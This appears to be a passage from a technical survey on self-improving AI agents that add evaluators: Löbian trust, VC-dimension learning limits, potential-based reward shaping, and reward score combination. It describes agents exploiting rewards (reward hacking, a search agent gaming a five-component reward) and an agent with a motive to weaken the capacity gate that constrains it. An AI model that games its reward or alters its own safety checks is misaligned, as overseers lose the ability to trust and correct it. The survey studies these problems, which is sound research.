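A theory can prove that a weaker theory is sound. The agent could therefore approve a checker that reasons in a weaker theory T′, but that checker could approve only a successor that is weaker still. An agent that starts with ten levels of theories can hand over to a successor at most ten times. Designers want the later versions of a self-improving system to be more capable, but here each version reasons in a weaker theory than the last.

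Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical methods that avoid the obstacle, but they considered the underlying puzzles only partly solved. A later forum post, *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, describes the existing solutions as "by no means satisfactory", even though they handle the standard test problems.

One of those test problems shows what can go wrong if the designers simply let the agent trust its later versions. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) call it the *procrastination paradox* in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. An agent must press a button at some point, on any day it likes, and it considers leaving the job to tomorrow's version. That version will act only after proving that the button will get pressed, and the agent trusts whatever that version proves. So the agent concludes that the button will get pressed and doesn't press it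 today. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

A chain of evaluators could fail if each one passed a doubtful result because it trusted a later one to make sure it got checked. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the naive approaches either permit this kind of mistake or stop the agent from approving even obviously safe changes to itself.

Both researchers worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of safe AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises their later work on the wider problem, which they call *Vingean reflection*. A self-improving agent can reason about smarter successors only in abstract terms, because to foresee each of their actions it would have to be just as smart. The online entry *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player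 cannot predict its exact thoughts, but it would not bother to think if it expected them to be aimed at losing.

The same holds for an added evaluator that is better than the agent at some task. The agent cannot foresee each verdict, so it needs some general reason to expect the verdicts to be good. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the usual expected utility framework fails to capture this situation. They doubt that real agents will act entirely on formal proofs, but regard proof as the best available formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor.

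### Trust without proof

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent that is very confident in an evaluator, but not certain of it, might escape the obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches what a positive result could look like. It considers an agent at two different moments and says that the first *trusts* the second if it does not prefer to modify the second when it has the chance. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent's earlier moments trust its later ones.

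Their agents follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. In one version of the theory, the agent picks its whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues assume that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, the agent could instead pick one in which it only pretends to modify itself, then acts as the modification would have made it act. Both policies produce the same behaviour and so have the same utility, which means the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles all its actions in one calculation and never has to trust anyone.

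In a more realistic version, the agent picks one action at a time, which means it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent must press a green or red button twice, and does not remember its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red now. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself, so a tiling theorem has to assume that this problem does not arise.

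In the most realistic theorem, the agent knows only that its later actions will be the best by its own rule, not what they will be. It must still know how much the best action will be worth, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They also assume each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one observation.

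An evaluator with authority over actions changes the agent's response in every situation where the agent consults it, so the theorem does not cover such evaluators. Demski and colleagues expect that later work can relax the theorem's restriction considerably but not remove it. An agent cannot learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because at any finite time it has seen only some of the consequences.

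Some of the agent's uncertainty is about things it could in principle work out. A network's weights already determine the score it will give to every possible idea, but the agent has not computed all those scores. Demski and colleagues call this *computational uncertainty*. They start from logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Early on, these probabilities can be almost arbitrary, so they are a poor basis for deciding what to commit to. Demski and colleagues suggest extra conditions that might fix this, but their tiling result for such agents is still a conjecture.

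### Learning from limited evidence

Most agents will judge a new evaluator by how well it does on data. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) asked when data can still support this judgement if the agent also keeps changing what it can learn.

They measure the flexibility of a family of models by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For example, one family consists of rules that approve an idea if its promise score is above a threshold, with a different threshold for each rule. Some rule in the family can approve any single idea and another can reject it, but no rule can approve the lower-scoring of two ideas and reject the higher-scoring one, so the family's VC dimension is 1. A more flexible family can fit more patterns, including accidental ones, so it needs more data.

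If a family of models has VC dimension K and the learner has m independent examples from a fixed source, the gap between a model's measured error and its true error is typically of the order of √(K/m) at worst. With 10,000 examples, this is about 0.03 for K = 10 and about 0.3 for K = 1,000. If K is finite, some fixed number of examples is enough to find a model close to the best in the family, whatever the source of the examples. No such number exists if K is infinite.

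In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent changes itself whenever it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility on the evidence it has. They describe a *utility-learning tension* between this criterion and the conditions for reliable learning. In one of their examples, an agent separates two classes with a polynomial and raises the polynomial's degree whenever this improves the fit. Without a cap on the degree, the agent can eventually fit any finite set of labels, even random ones.

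The paper's main theorem covers the family of all models the agent could reach through its own rule for changing itself. The learning guarantee still holds if and only if this family has a finite VC dimension. In that case, the usual bound applies to the whole family, including whichever model the agent ends up with. If the dimension is infinite, the agent can always reach models that fit every possible labeling of ever larger sets of examples, and the classical impossibility result applies.

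Limiting each stage separately is not enough. A finished evaluator with frozen weights is a single fixed rule, and a family containing only one rule has a VC dimension of 0. But if the agent could build any evaluator, the combined family would contain every possible rule and have infinite VC dimension.

### A growing set of evaluators

Wang and colleagues' theorem applies directly to collections of evaluators when the evaluators predict labels, although their paper does not analyse such collections. Suppose the research agent has a log of 2,000 ideas, each marked as a success or a failure. It builds several evaluators and approves an idea if a weighted sum of their scores is high enough. With n evaluators and an adjustable threshold, the VC dimension of these rules is at most n + 1. The log has plenty of data for setting the weights of twenty evaluators. With 2,000 sufficiently different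 evaluators, the agent can find weights that reproduce any pattern of successes and failures in the log, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the weights will judge the next idea correctly. If the agent can keep adding such evaluators forever, no log is long enough to guarantee reliable weights.

The number of evaluators matters much less if the agent only picks one from a list fixed in advance. A list of N fixed rules has a VC dimension of at most log₂ N, which is about 10 for a thousand rules and 20 for a million. The agent loses the guarantee when it can extend the list without limit in response to what it finds.

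Some evaluators reduce the number of models the agent can reach. Wang and colleagues treat a component that approves or rejects changes as a filter, and a strict enough filter can restore a guarantee that the agent would otherwise lose. Their proposed filter has two gates. The *capacity gate* accepts a change only if the new models stay within a family whose VC dimension has a fixed cap. The *validation gate* also requires the error on a separate set of examples to fall by at least 2s + τ, where τ is a chosen margin and s is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any model in the family. The old and new measurements may each be off by s in opposite directions, so a measured fall of 2s + τ implies a true fall of at least τ.

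This also limits the number of changes. If the agent starts with an error of 0.30, the best model in the family has an error of 0.10, and τ is 0.01, the agent can make at most 20 changes. It can use the same validation examples throughout, as long as its designers fixed the family and the thresholds before looking at those examples.

The theorem does not show that an agent without a cap will learn badly. Large neural networks often do far better than worst-case bounds suggest, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their proof that an agent will keep expanding until it loses the guarantee also assumes a utility function that directly rewards greater capacity. Without such a reward, an agent without a cap might stop expanding by itself, though this is not guaranteed.

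An agent can also pass both gates and still have a poor evaluator. The guarantee concerns errors in predicting labels, so if the labels record which ideas looked promising, the agent learns only to predict which ideas look promising. The guarantee also assumes that training and validation examples come independently from one fixed source, but a promise score that decides which ideas the agent tests will change what goes into its log. Wang and colleagues say that data gathered this way need other statistical methods. They also leave open how to calculate a reliable cap when an agent combines several components, because capping each component may not cap the combination.

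The gates protect the agent only if it cannot weaken them, and an agent that wants a change the capacity gate forbids has a reason to alter the gate. Wang and colleagues suggest three remedies: make the gate impossible to change, have something outside the agent enforce it, or require every change to the gate to preserve the cap. Under the third, each gate must verify that the next one preserves the cap. This resembles a chain of proof-based checkers, although a cap on capacity is a far narrower property to certify than the soundness of all the checker's reasoning. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this regress.

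## Critics and bonus rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The gates that Wang and colleagues propose test every change on data before the agent adopts it. Some evaluators don't need this test, because they enter the agent's learning or search through a formula that keeps them from changing which policy is best. In several cases the proof holds even if the evaluator is badly wrong. Researchers developed these formulas to help human designers speed up training. Applying them to evaluators that an agent builds for itself is an inference, though the mathematics does not depend on who built the evaluator.

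### A critic used as a baseline

In *policy-gradient* learning, the agent picks actions at random, with probabilities that depend on adjustable parameters such as the weights of a network. It then changes the parameters to make each action more likely, in proportion to the *return*, the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. Let π(a|s) be the probability of action a in state s, R the return, and ∇ the gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters raises a quantity fastest. The average update is

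E[ R · ∇ log π(a|s) ].

Returns depend heavily on luck, so single updates are noisy. To reduce the noise, developers subtract a baseline b(s), usually a critic's estimate of the return from state s, and use R − b(s) in place of R. This changes the average update by −b(s) times

Σ π(a|s) · ∇ log π(a|s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) = ∇ Σ π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0.

The sums run over all actions. The first step holds because ∇ log π equals ∇π/π, and the last because the probabilities always add up to 1.

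Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with probability ½ each, and the actions earn rewards of 101 and 100. If the agent's only parameter is the probability of the first action, its updates are +202 after the first action and −200 after the second, which average 1. Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 from the rewards makes both updates +1. A very inaccurate critic that estimated the return at 1,000 would give updates of −1,798 and +1,800, which still average 1.

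The critic's quality therefore affects the noise but not the average direction. Noise can still determine where learning ends up. *Zero Collapse* (2026) examined environments in which reward suddenly drops to zero past a threshold. At a low learning rate, agents without a baseline kept falling out of the high-reward region, but adding a baseline made this much rarer. At a learning rate ten times higher, a baseline did not prevent failed runs.

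The proof requires that the baseline not depend on the action the agent picked. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) warns that breaking this condition biases the gradient and can leave the agent with a worse policy. A critic that reads a language model's answer before setting its baseline would generally break the condition. A common alternative is to compare each answer with the average reward of other answers to the same prompt. Some methods include the answer's own reward in the average, which makes the baseline depend on that answer. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that with G answers this only multiplies the update by (G − 1)/G, or 7/8 for eight answers, which developers can offset with the learning rate.

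### A critic that replaces real returns

Many methods give the critic more influence. They don't wait for the rest of the episode, but add the next reward to the critic's estimate V of everything after it:

r + γ·V(s′).

This method, called *bootstrapping*, reduces noise because the estimate leaves out the randomness of later steps. But as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, an inaccurate critic now biases the agent's updates. Suppose two actions earn no immediate reward and lead to states worth 6 and 5, but the critic rates them at 4 and 7. The agent learns to prefer the second action. If the same critic were used only as a baseline, it would not cause this error, because the real returns would still favour the first action.

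This kind of error can be hard to notice because the critic often learns from its own estimates too. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) tracked *explained variance*, the share of the variation in a critic's training target that the critic predicts. With a bootstrapped target, which is made partly of the critic's own predictions, this share quickly approached 1. That is normally a sign of a good fit, but the policy's training remained unstable. Training the critic on the final reward instead made learning more stable, even though the policy's updates still used some bootstrapping.

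A critic is usually least accurate when the agent has just added it. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) trained a language-model agent on tasks with many steps. A critic with random starting weights made the policy collapse immediately unless the critic had a warm-up phase. Setting the critic's starting bias term to 0.1 also prevented the collapse. When an episode stopped early, the agent learned faster and succeeded more often if it treated the rest of the episode as worth zero than if it used the critic's estimate, apparently because a predictable underestimate was safer than an unreliable estimate.

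### A learned heuristic in search

A search program can look for the lowest-cost plan by extending partial plans one step at a time. The standard method, A*, always extends the partial plan with the lowest g + h, where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost. This estimate, called a *heuristic*, is an evaluator that guides search, and an agent could learn it from its past searches.

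A* returns a cheapest plan if h never overestimates the remaining cost and is zero at the goal. Suppose the cheapest plan costs 10 and the program is about to return one that costs 12. Some first part of the cheapest plan is still waiting in the queue, and its g + h is at most 10, so the program would have extended that part first. (The program must also reconsider a state whenever it finds a cheaper route there.)

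*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) groups A* with other methods that rely on optimism. Branch-and-bound discards a set of plans only when an optimistic estimate shows that none can beat the best plan so far. R-max, a learning algorithm, assumes that any action it has rarely tried leads to the highest possible value. Optimism works because the program examines options whose value it overestimates and corrects the mistake, but it may never examine an option whose value it underestimates.

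A trained network will usually overestimate some remaining costs and underestimate others. If it never overestimates by more than δ, the same argument shows that A* returns a plan that costs at most δ more than the cheapest one. But δ is a worst-case error, like the ε of Tětek and colleagues' misaligned agent. The research agent that tests only its twenty highest-scoring ideas has no such guarantee, because it stops without a bound on how well the other ideas could have done.

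### The shaping theorem

An agent can also add an evaluator's output to its reward. Designers call this *reward shaping* and use it when the real reward comes too rarely for the agent to learn from. Reward shaping can go badly wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

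A smaller example has three states. From A, the agent can only go to B. From B, it can go back to A or on to the end, which earns a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, going straight to the end is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 from A, and circling between A and B forever is worth 0. Now suppose that the agent also gets a bonus of 3 each time it reaches B. Finishing is worth

3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12,

but circling earns the bonus at every second step and is worth

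3 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.81² × 3 + … = 3/0.19 ≈ 15.8.

The best policy now never finishes. Any bonus above about 2.1 has this effect here, but a designer could not work out that limit without already knowing the rewards and the routes.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. It starts from a *potential* Φ, a function that gives each state a number. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, its bonus is

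F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains potential when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves. In the example, let Φ(B) = 3 and let Φ be zero elsewhere. Moving from A to B adds a bonus of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and leaving B in either direction subtracts 3. Finishing is worth 2.7 + 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 9, and each lap of the circle is worth 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.

| Bonus | Value of finishing | Value of circling forever |
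|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 |
| 3 for reaching B | 12 | 15.8 |
| Potential-based, with Φ(B) = 3 | 9 | 0 |

The general proof adds up the bonuses along any path from a starting state s0:

γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0) + γ·(γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)) + γ²·(γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)) + … = −Φ(s0).

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only −Φ(s0) remains. The agent cannot change where it starts, so the bonus lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. For instance, from B, finishing is worth 7 instead of 10, and going back to A once and then finishing is worth 5.1 instead of 8.1. A policy that was within 1% of the best possible return therefore still falls short by the same amount of reward, and the ranking of policies does not change.

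Individual steps round a loop can still earn a positive bonus, as the step from A to B does. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem rules out only a net gain from completing the loop. For tasks that never end, the potentials must also stay within some limit for the argument to hold.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the bonus only rescales the whole reward. A plain bonus of 1 is harmless in the example, but it could cause circling in a task with a smaller final reward.

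The theorem holds for any potential, so even an inaccurate critic leaves the best policy unchanged. The best potential is the true value of each state under the best policy, so a critic that estimates those values well makes a good one. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images to build the potential and refine it as training proceeds. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the best policy stays the same even if the potential changes during training, as long as the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same one that was added when it entered.

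Added rewards rarely have the potential-based form unless someone designs them that way. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the rewards a language model wrote in its experiments are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, and that a bonus at every step can encourage an agent to put off finishing. *TACO* (2026) uses the potential-based form to train language models to use tools, but its training method only approximates the conditions of the proof. The paper therefore treats the theorem as an argument that the method is sound, not as a guarantee for the whole system.

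### Curiosity bonuses that trap a learner

When rewards are rare, an agent may need a reason to explore. Researchers often add an *intrinsic* bonus, which the agent computes itself, to the *extrinsic* reward that comes from the task. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) describes two main kinds. One rewards the agent for visiting states it has seldom seen, and the other rewards it for encountering things it failed to predict. Both tend to fade as the agent learns. The second kind can also trap the agent in front of something it will never learn to predict. Burda and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 by putting a screen of random images in a simulated maze. The agent stayed in front of the screen.

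These bonuses depend on the agent's whole history, and often on a network that is still learning, so the original theorem doesn't cover them. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to such bonuses with a method called PBIM. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when PBIM takes them all back. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 at the first step of a five-step episode leads to a deduction of 1/0.9⁴, or about 1.52, at the last step. The deduction is larger than the bonus because the agent discounts it more.

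At any moment, the bonuses still to come and their share of the final deduction cancel out. Only the deduction for bonuses already received remains, and the agent's next action cannot change it. This holds only if no bonus depends on actions the agent takes after receiving it. Most curiosity bonuses meet this condition, but *empowerment*, which rewards an agent for having many options, does not.

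The large final deduction can temporarily lead the agent to treat states late in an episode as bad. A normalised version of PBIM therefore subtracts the average bonus at each step, so that the bonuses and the final deduction both average about zero.

Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM in DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before that, and an episode lasts at most 640 steps. The curiosity bonus was α/n for the nth visit to a state. In the setting with the strongest bonus, α was 0.025 and γ was 0.995. Reaching the goal one step later then reduces the discounted reward by at most 0.005, while a second visit to the same state adds 0.0125, so the agent gains by delaying.

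*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) adds a more general method, generalised reward matching (GRM), which can take back each bonus after a fixed delay instead of at the end. The paper proves that GRM covers every potential-based bonus that leaves the best policies unchanged. The table gives results for the same DoorKey setting.

| Bonus | Training steps until the agent settled | Steps per episode afterwards |
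|---|---|---|
| None | Did not settle | 634.8 |
| Plain curiosity | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM, not normalised | Did not settle | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, 10-step delay, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, 1-step delay, not normalised | 5.86 million | 35.7 |

Converting the bonus usually helped, but the four converted bonuses led to very different behaviour even though all four have the same best policies. One agent hardly ever reached the goal, and another took about 15 steps more than necessary. When the bonuses were weaker, the agent trained without one found the shortest routes, at 35.9 steps, but it learned more slowly than the agent trained with normalised PBIM.

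A second test used a grid with a cliff along the direct route to the goal. Agents with an unconverted curiosity bonus kept exploring and did not learn to reach the goal, while agents with normalised PBIM did as well as agents without a bonus.

### Adjusting the bonus for each action

PBIM failed in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with long episodes and very rare rewards. The agents quickly learned to stand still and never scored a point. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, traced the failure to the final deduction. Over 4,500 steps with γ = 0.99, the deduction for an early bonus is about 10¹⁹ times the bonus itself.

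Their alternative, ADOPS, changes a bonus only when it would otherwise alter which actions look good. It uses one critic for the extrinsic reward and another for the intrinsic bonus. Suppose that from some state, the agent's present policy would bring 10 in extrinsic reward and 1 in bonuses, while one action would bring 8 and 4. The action's total of 12 beats the present 11, although the action is worse for the task, so ADOPS cuts the bonus until the total is just below 11. If the action had brought only 2 in bonuses, its total would have been 10, and ADOPS would have changed nothing. When an action is at least as good for the task as the present policy, ADOPS raises the bonus if necessary so that the action doesn't look worse.

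This allows bonuses that the earlier methods cannot use. For example, a bonus that copies the extrinsic reward changes no preferences, but PBIM would still subtract all of it and discard useful information. This is consistent with the converse that Ng and colleagues proved, because that result concerns bonuses that must be safe in every environment, while ADOPS relies on estimates of what actions are worth in one particular environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) similarly characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task, which is wider than the potential-based set.

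ADOPS has a weaker guarantee than the shaping theorem. The theorem holds for any potential, but the main ADOPS proof uses the true values of states and actions, and the agent has only its critics' estimates. Forbes and colleagues extend the proof to estimates by assuming that the critics' errors stay within bounds as they learn. They also assume that training never settles on a policy if changing one action in one state would clearly improve it.

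In Montezuma's Revenge, all versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than the plain curiosity bonus, while the GRM versions scored significantly lower. Only one ADOPS version's advantage over plain curiosity was statistically significant (p = 0.038, with 20 runs per method). That version phased in the correction because the critics are poor early in training, so the agent lacked full protection for much of the training. Another method reduced the curiosity bonus to zero by the halfway point, and its scores fell as the bonus faded and did not recover. The results favour ADOPS, but they come from a single game.

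### Agents that have not finished learning

A proof that shaping preserves the best policies guarantees little for an agent that never reaches one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning without limit, for example by steering exploration away from useful states. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why for a common family of methods, in which agents keep *Q-values*, running estimates of what each action is worth in each state. It proves that adding a fixed potential Φ has the same effect as adding Φ to the starting Q-values. The potential is therefore a first guess that experience later overwrites, and an agent with too little experience keeps part of it.

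Even a perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each state as the potential. With this potential, the best actions bring a shaped reward of zero and all others bring less. Agents whose Q-values started at 0 learned quickly. Those that started at 1 overvalued every untried action and had to test them all, while those that started at −1 tended to stick with the first poor action they tried. Neither of these two groups had settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that, on a humanoid robot, potential-based bonuses barely sped up learning compared with ordinary ones, though their results depended less on the size of the bonuses.

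An agent that looks only a few steps ahead has a similar problem, because it doesn't count the later step that subtracts the potential it gained. In the three-state example, suppose Φ(A) is mistakenly set to 20. An agent at B that considers only its next reward compares 0.9 × 20 − 3 = 15 for going back to A with 10 − 3 = 7 for finishing. It therefore circles forever, although finishing is still the best policy.

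### Where an episode ends

The bonuses also do not cancel completely when an episode ends. After N steps, they add up to γ^N·Φ(sN) − Φ(s0), and the agent's choices can affect the final state sN. Grześ gives an example with two possible end states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the agent starts from a state with zero potential and γ = 0.9, the first is worth 900 and the second 109. The bonus makes the agent prefer the end state with the lower reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

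The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. Müller and Kudenko stress that this includes episodes cut off after a fixed number of steps, even if the agent was in an ordinary state. Leaving the potential nonzero can also affect several agents at once. In a two-player game that Grześ analyses, a large potential on an end state with a reward of −10 creates a new equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing its behaviour alone.

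### When the task changes

An evaluator may remain in use after the task it was built for has ended. In *A new Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Badnava and Mozayani (2019) deliberately build potentials from knowledge gained in earlier tasks. The shaping theorem allows any potential, so an outdated one does not change the best policy in the new task, though it can slow learning. An outdated critic used as a baseline only adds noise.

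The other additions depend more on the old task. A heuristic that never overestimated path costs may start to overestimate them once a shortcut opens, and A* can then miss the shortcut. ADOPS would adjust bonuses with critics trained on the old reward until they relearned. PBIM subtracts its bonuses at the end of an episode, so if an agent moved from training episodes to open-ended work and kept learning, the subtraction would never happen and its curiosity bonus would become an ordinary bonus. An agent could also keep the potential but lose the formula that turns it into a bonus. If the agent in the example still received 3 for reaching B but no longer lost anything on leaving, it would go back to circling.

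## Reward models and preference modules that change what the agent pursues

Most evaluators lack the special form that leaves the best policy unchanged. A reward model learned from people's judgements, or a preference module that scores plans by its own standard, can make the agent prefer a plan that u1 ranks lower. The size of the loss in u1 depends on the rule that combines the two scores and on where the new evaluator errs.

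### Rules for combining two scores

An agent has to choose one of three plans. Its original objective scores plan A at 10, plan B at 9 and plan C at 2, while a new module scores them at 1, 3 and 12. Which plan the agent chooses depends on the rule it uses to combine the two sets of scores.

| Rule | Results for A, B and C | Choice | Guarantee for u1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 11, 12, 14 | C | The loss is at most the spread of the module's scores, here 11 |
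| Multiply the scores | 10, 27, 24 | B | The choice keeps at least a twelfth of the best u1 score, because the module's scores differ by a factor of 12 |
| Veto plans with a module score below 2 | A drops out | B | The choice is the best by u1 among the plans that pass, but the loss has no limit |
| Let the module choose among plans within 1 point of the best u1 score | A and B qualify | B | The loss is at most 1 |
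| Use the module only to break ties | No ties | A | There is no loss |

If the agent adds the two scores, it picks C even though u1 ranks C last, because C beats A by 11 points on the module's score and loses by only 8 on u1. If the module's score is first multiplied by a weight, the agent picks A when the weight is below 0.5, B when it is between 0.5 and about 0.78, and C above that. But a learned score has no natural unit, so the right weight is hard to determine. An ideal agent that judged the new rule by u1 would refuse to add the scores here, because getting C instead of A would lose it 8 points on u1, but one that already chose by the sum would protect that rule.

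A veto controls which plans the agent may carry out, but not how much it gives up. With a threshold of 4 instead of 2, only C would pass. With a threshold of 13, no plan would pass, and the agent would need a default action.

Tie-breaking protects u1 completely. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives learning algorithms for this rule and proves that they converge to policies that maximise the first reward and then maximise the second without reducing the first. (The section on human correction returns to this ordering.) Finely graded scores seldom tie, though, so the module rarely affects the choice. Letting the agent give up 1 point of u1 per choice gives the module more influence, but the losses can add up to 50 points over fifty choices.

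### Combined rewards in training

Ties are common when the main reward is coarse, as it often is for language models. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics, coding, instruction following and writing. Each task had a main reward, such as whether a mathematical answer was correct, and an added reward for short responses. A *gate* capped the added reward of any response that failed the main test. They started from the standard training method, which samples eight responses to each prompt, rescales each reward to have the same spread within the group, and adds the rescaled rewards.

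Rescaling can turn a tiny difference into a large one. If all eight answers are correct and one has a length score 0.01 below the others, that answer gets a combined score of −2.47. In a group with four short correct answers and four wrong ones, each wrong answer gets −1.87. A correct answer with a few extra words can therefore score lower than a wrong answer in another group.

Dropping the added rewards raised one model's mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered its writing score by 5.3. Leng and colleagues instead replaced each set of added scores with the closest set that never reverses the main reward's ranking of responses. Their default version also gives equal added scores to all responses that earn the maximum main reward. On each of three models, it beat the standard method by an average of more than four points across 15 benchmarks. However, the constraint depends on the quality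 of the main reward, which for writing was a language model's judgement.

One of the seven existing methods in the comparison used the added rewards only to rank correct answers against each other, which is close to tie-breaking. It had the lowest mathematics score of the seven on all three models. The convergence proof for tie-breaking describes the end result of learning, but these models stopped training after 300 steps. Before learning converges, updates that make correct answers shorter can presumably also change how the model tackles problems it cannot yet solve.

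Another option is to multiply the rewards. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that multiplication acts as a gate when the main reward is either 0 or 1. With graded rewards, multiplication shortened responses without lowering the task reward, while hard gates did worse on the task and made responses too short. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) also moved away from plain addition, making the bonuses depend on a correct answer after a search agent learned to exploit its five-component reward.

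### When two rewards can conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that an added evaluator can almost never differ from u1 without sometimes working against it. They call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. Two reward functions are *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order, and a reward function is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same value. The theorem is that, over the set of all policies, two unhackable reward functions must be equivalent unless one of them is trivial.

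A module that only simplifies u1 shows why. Suppose it gives plans A and B a 1 for "good" and plan C a 0 for "bad". It ignores the difference between A and B without reversing u1's order among the three plans. But a policy can also choose at random. A policy that picks A with a probability of 95% and C with 5% has an expected u1 score of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6 and an expected module score of 0.95. Always picking B gives 9 and 1, so the random policy scores higher under u1 but lower under the module.

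The general proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, where the reward for each state and action is weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. If these visit counts are coordinates, each reward function corresponds to a direction, and policies further in that direction have higher value under that reward function. Whenever two reward functions have different directions, some small step goes forwards along one and backwards along the other. If the set of policies extends in every direction around some policy, taking a small enough step of this kind from it leads to another policy in the set, and the two reward functions rank the two policies in opposite orders.

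The theorem still holds when restricted to policies within any fixed distance of the best, or to policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state, because both sets have this kind of room.

This result does not hold for finite sets of policies, such as the set of policies that never choose at random. For finite sets, an unhackable reward function that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the original exists as long as the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line, an extra condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found to be necessary.

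Such a reward function can still be hard to find. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean three rooms of equal value. If its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, no conflict arises. If it counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, even though two rooms are worth more than one. Leaving rooms out of the reward is safe here only if the omitted rooms are together worth no more than any single room that remains.

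Skalse and colleagues do not discuss evaluators that an agent adds to itself, but the sum of u1 and a module's score is itself a reward function, so the theorem covers it. Either the sum ranks all policies exactly as u1 does, as with a potential-based bonus, or some change of policy raises the sum and lowers u1. (The remaining case, in which the two scores cancel and the sum is constant, gives the agent nothing to pursue.)

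The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not that the agent will find it. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a disagreement over two policies that no training process would reach, and it treats a tiny loss the same as a disaster. They conclude that developers should use learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then check the policy before deploying it.

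An agent can have the same problem without adding any new reward. If it evaluates plans with a learned world model, errors in the model can make it rank two policies in the wrong order even though u1 is correct. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that this is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. This time, restricting the agent to a finite set does not generally avoid the problem, but the paper derives a planning horizon within which a weaker guarantee holds.

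### Low error and high regret

An agent usually tests a new reward model on data it already has. *Regret* is the difference in true value between the best policy and the one the agent later ends up with. A reward model can have very low error on the data and still lead to high regret.

Suppose the research agent's reward model scores ordinary plans perfectly, and the best of these is worth 0.8. One plan in a thousand is of an odd kind that is worth nothing, but the model scores it 1. On plans like those in the agent's log, the average error is only 0.001, and a log of 500 plans has a 61% chance of containing no odd plan. But an agent that always picks the highest-scoring plan will pick an odd one every time, with a regret of 0.8.

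If a reward model mis-scores unusual plans, the mistake is harmless while those plans are rare, but optimisation makes them common. The model's data come from the old policy, and the new policy is optimised towards the plans that score highest, which may be the ones the model scores least accurately.

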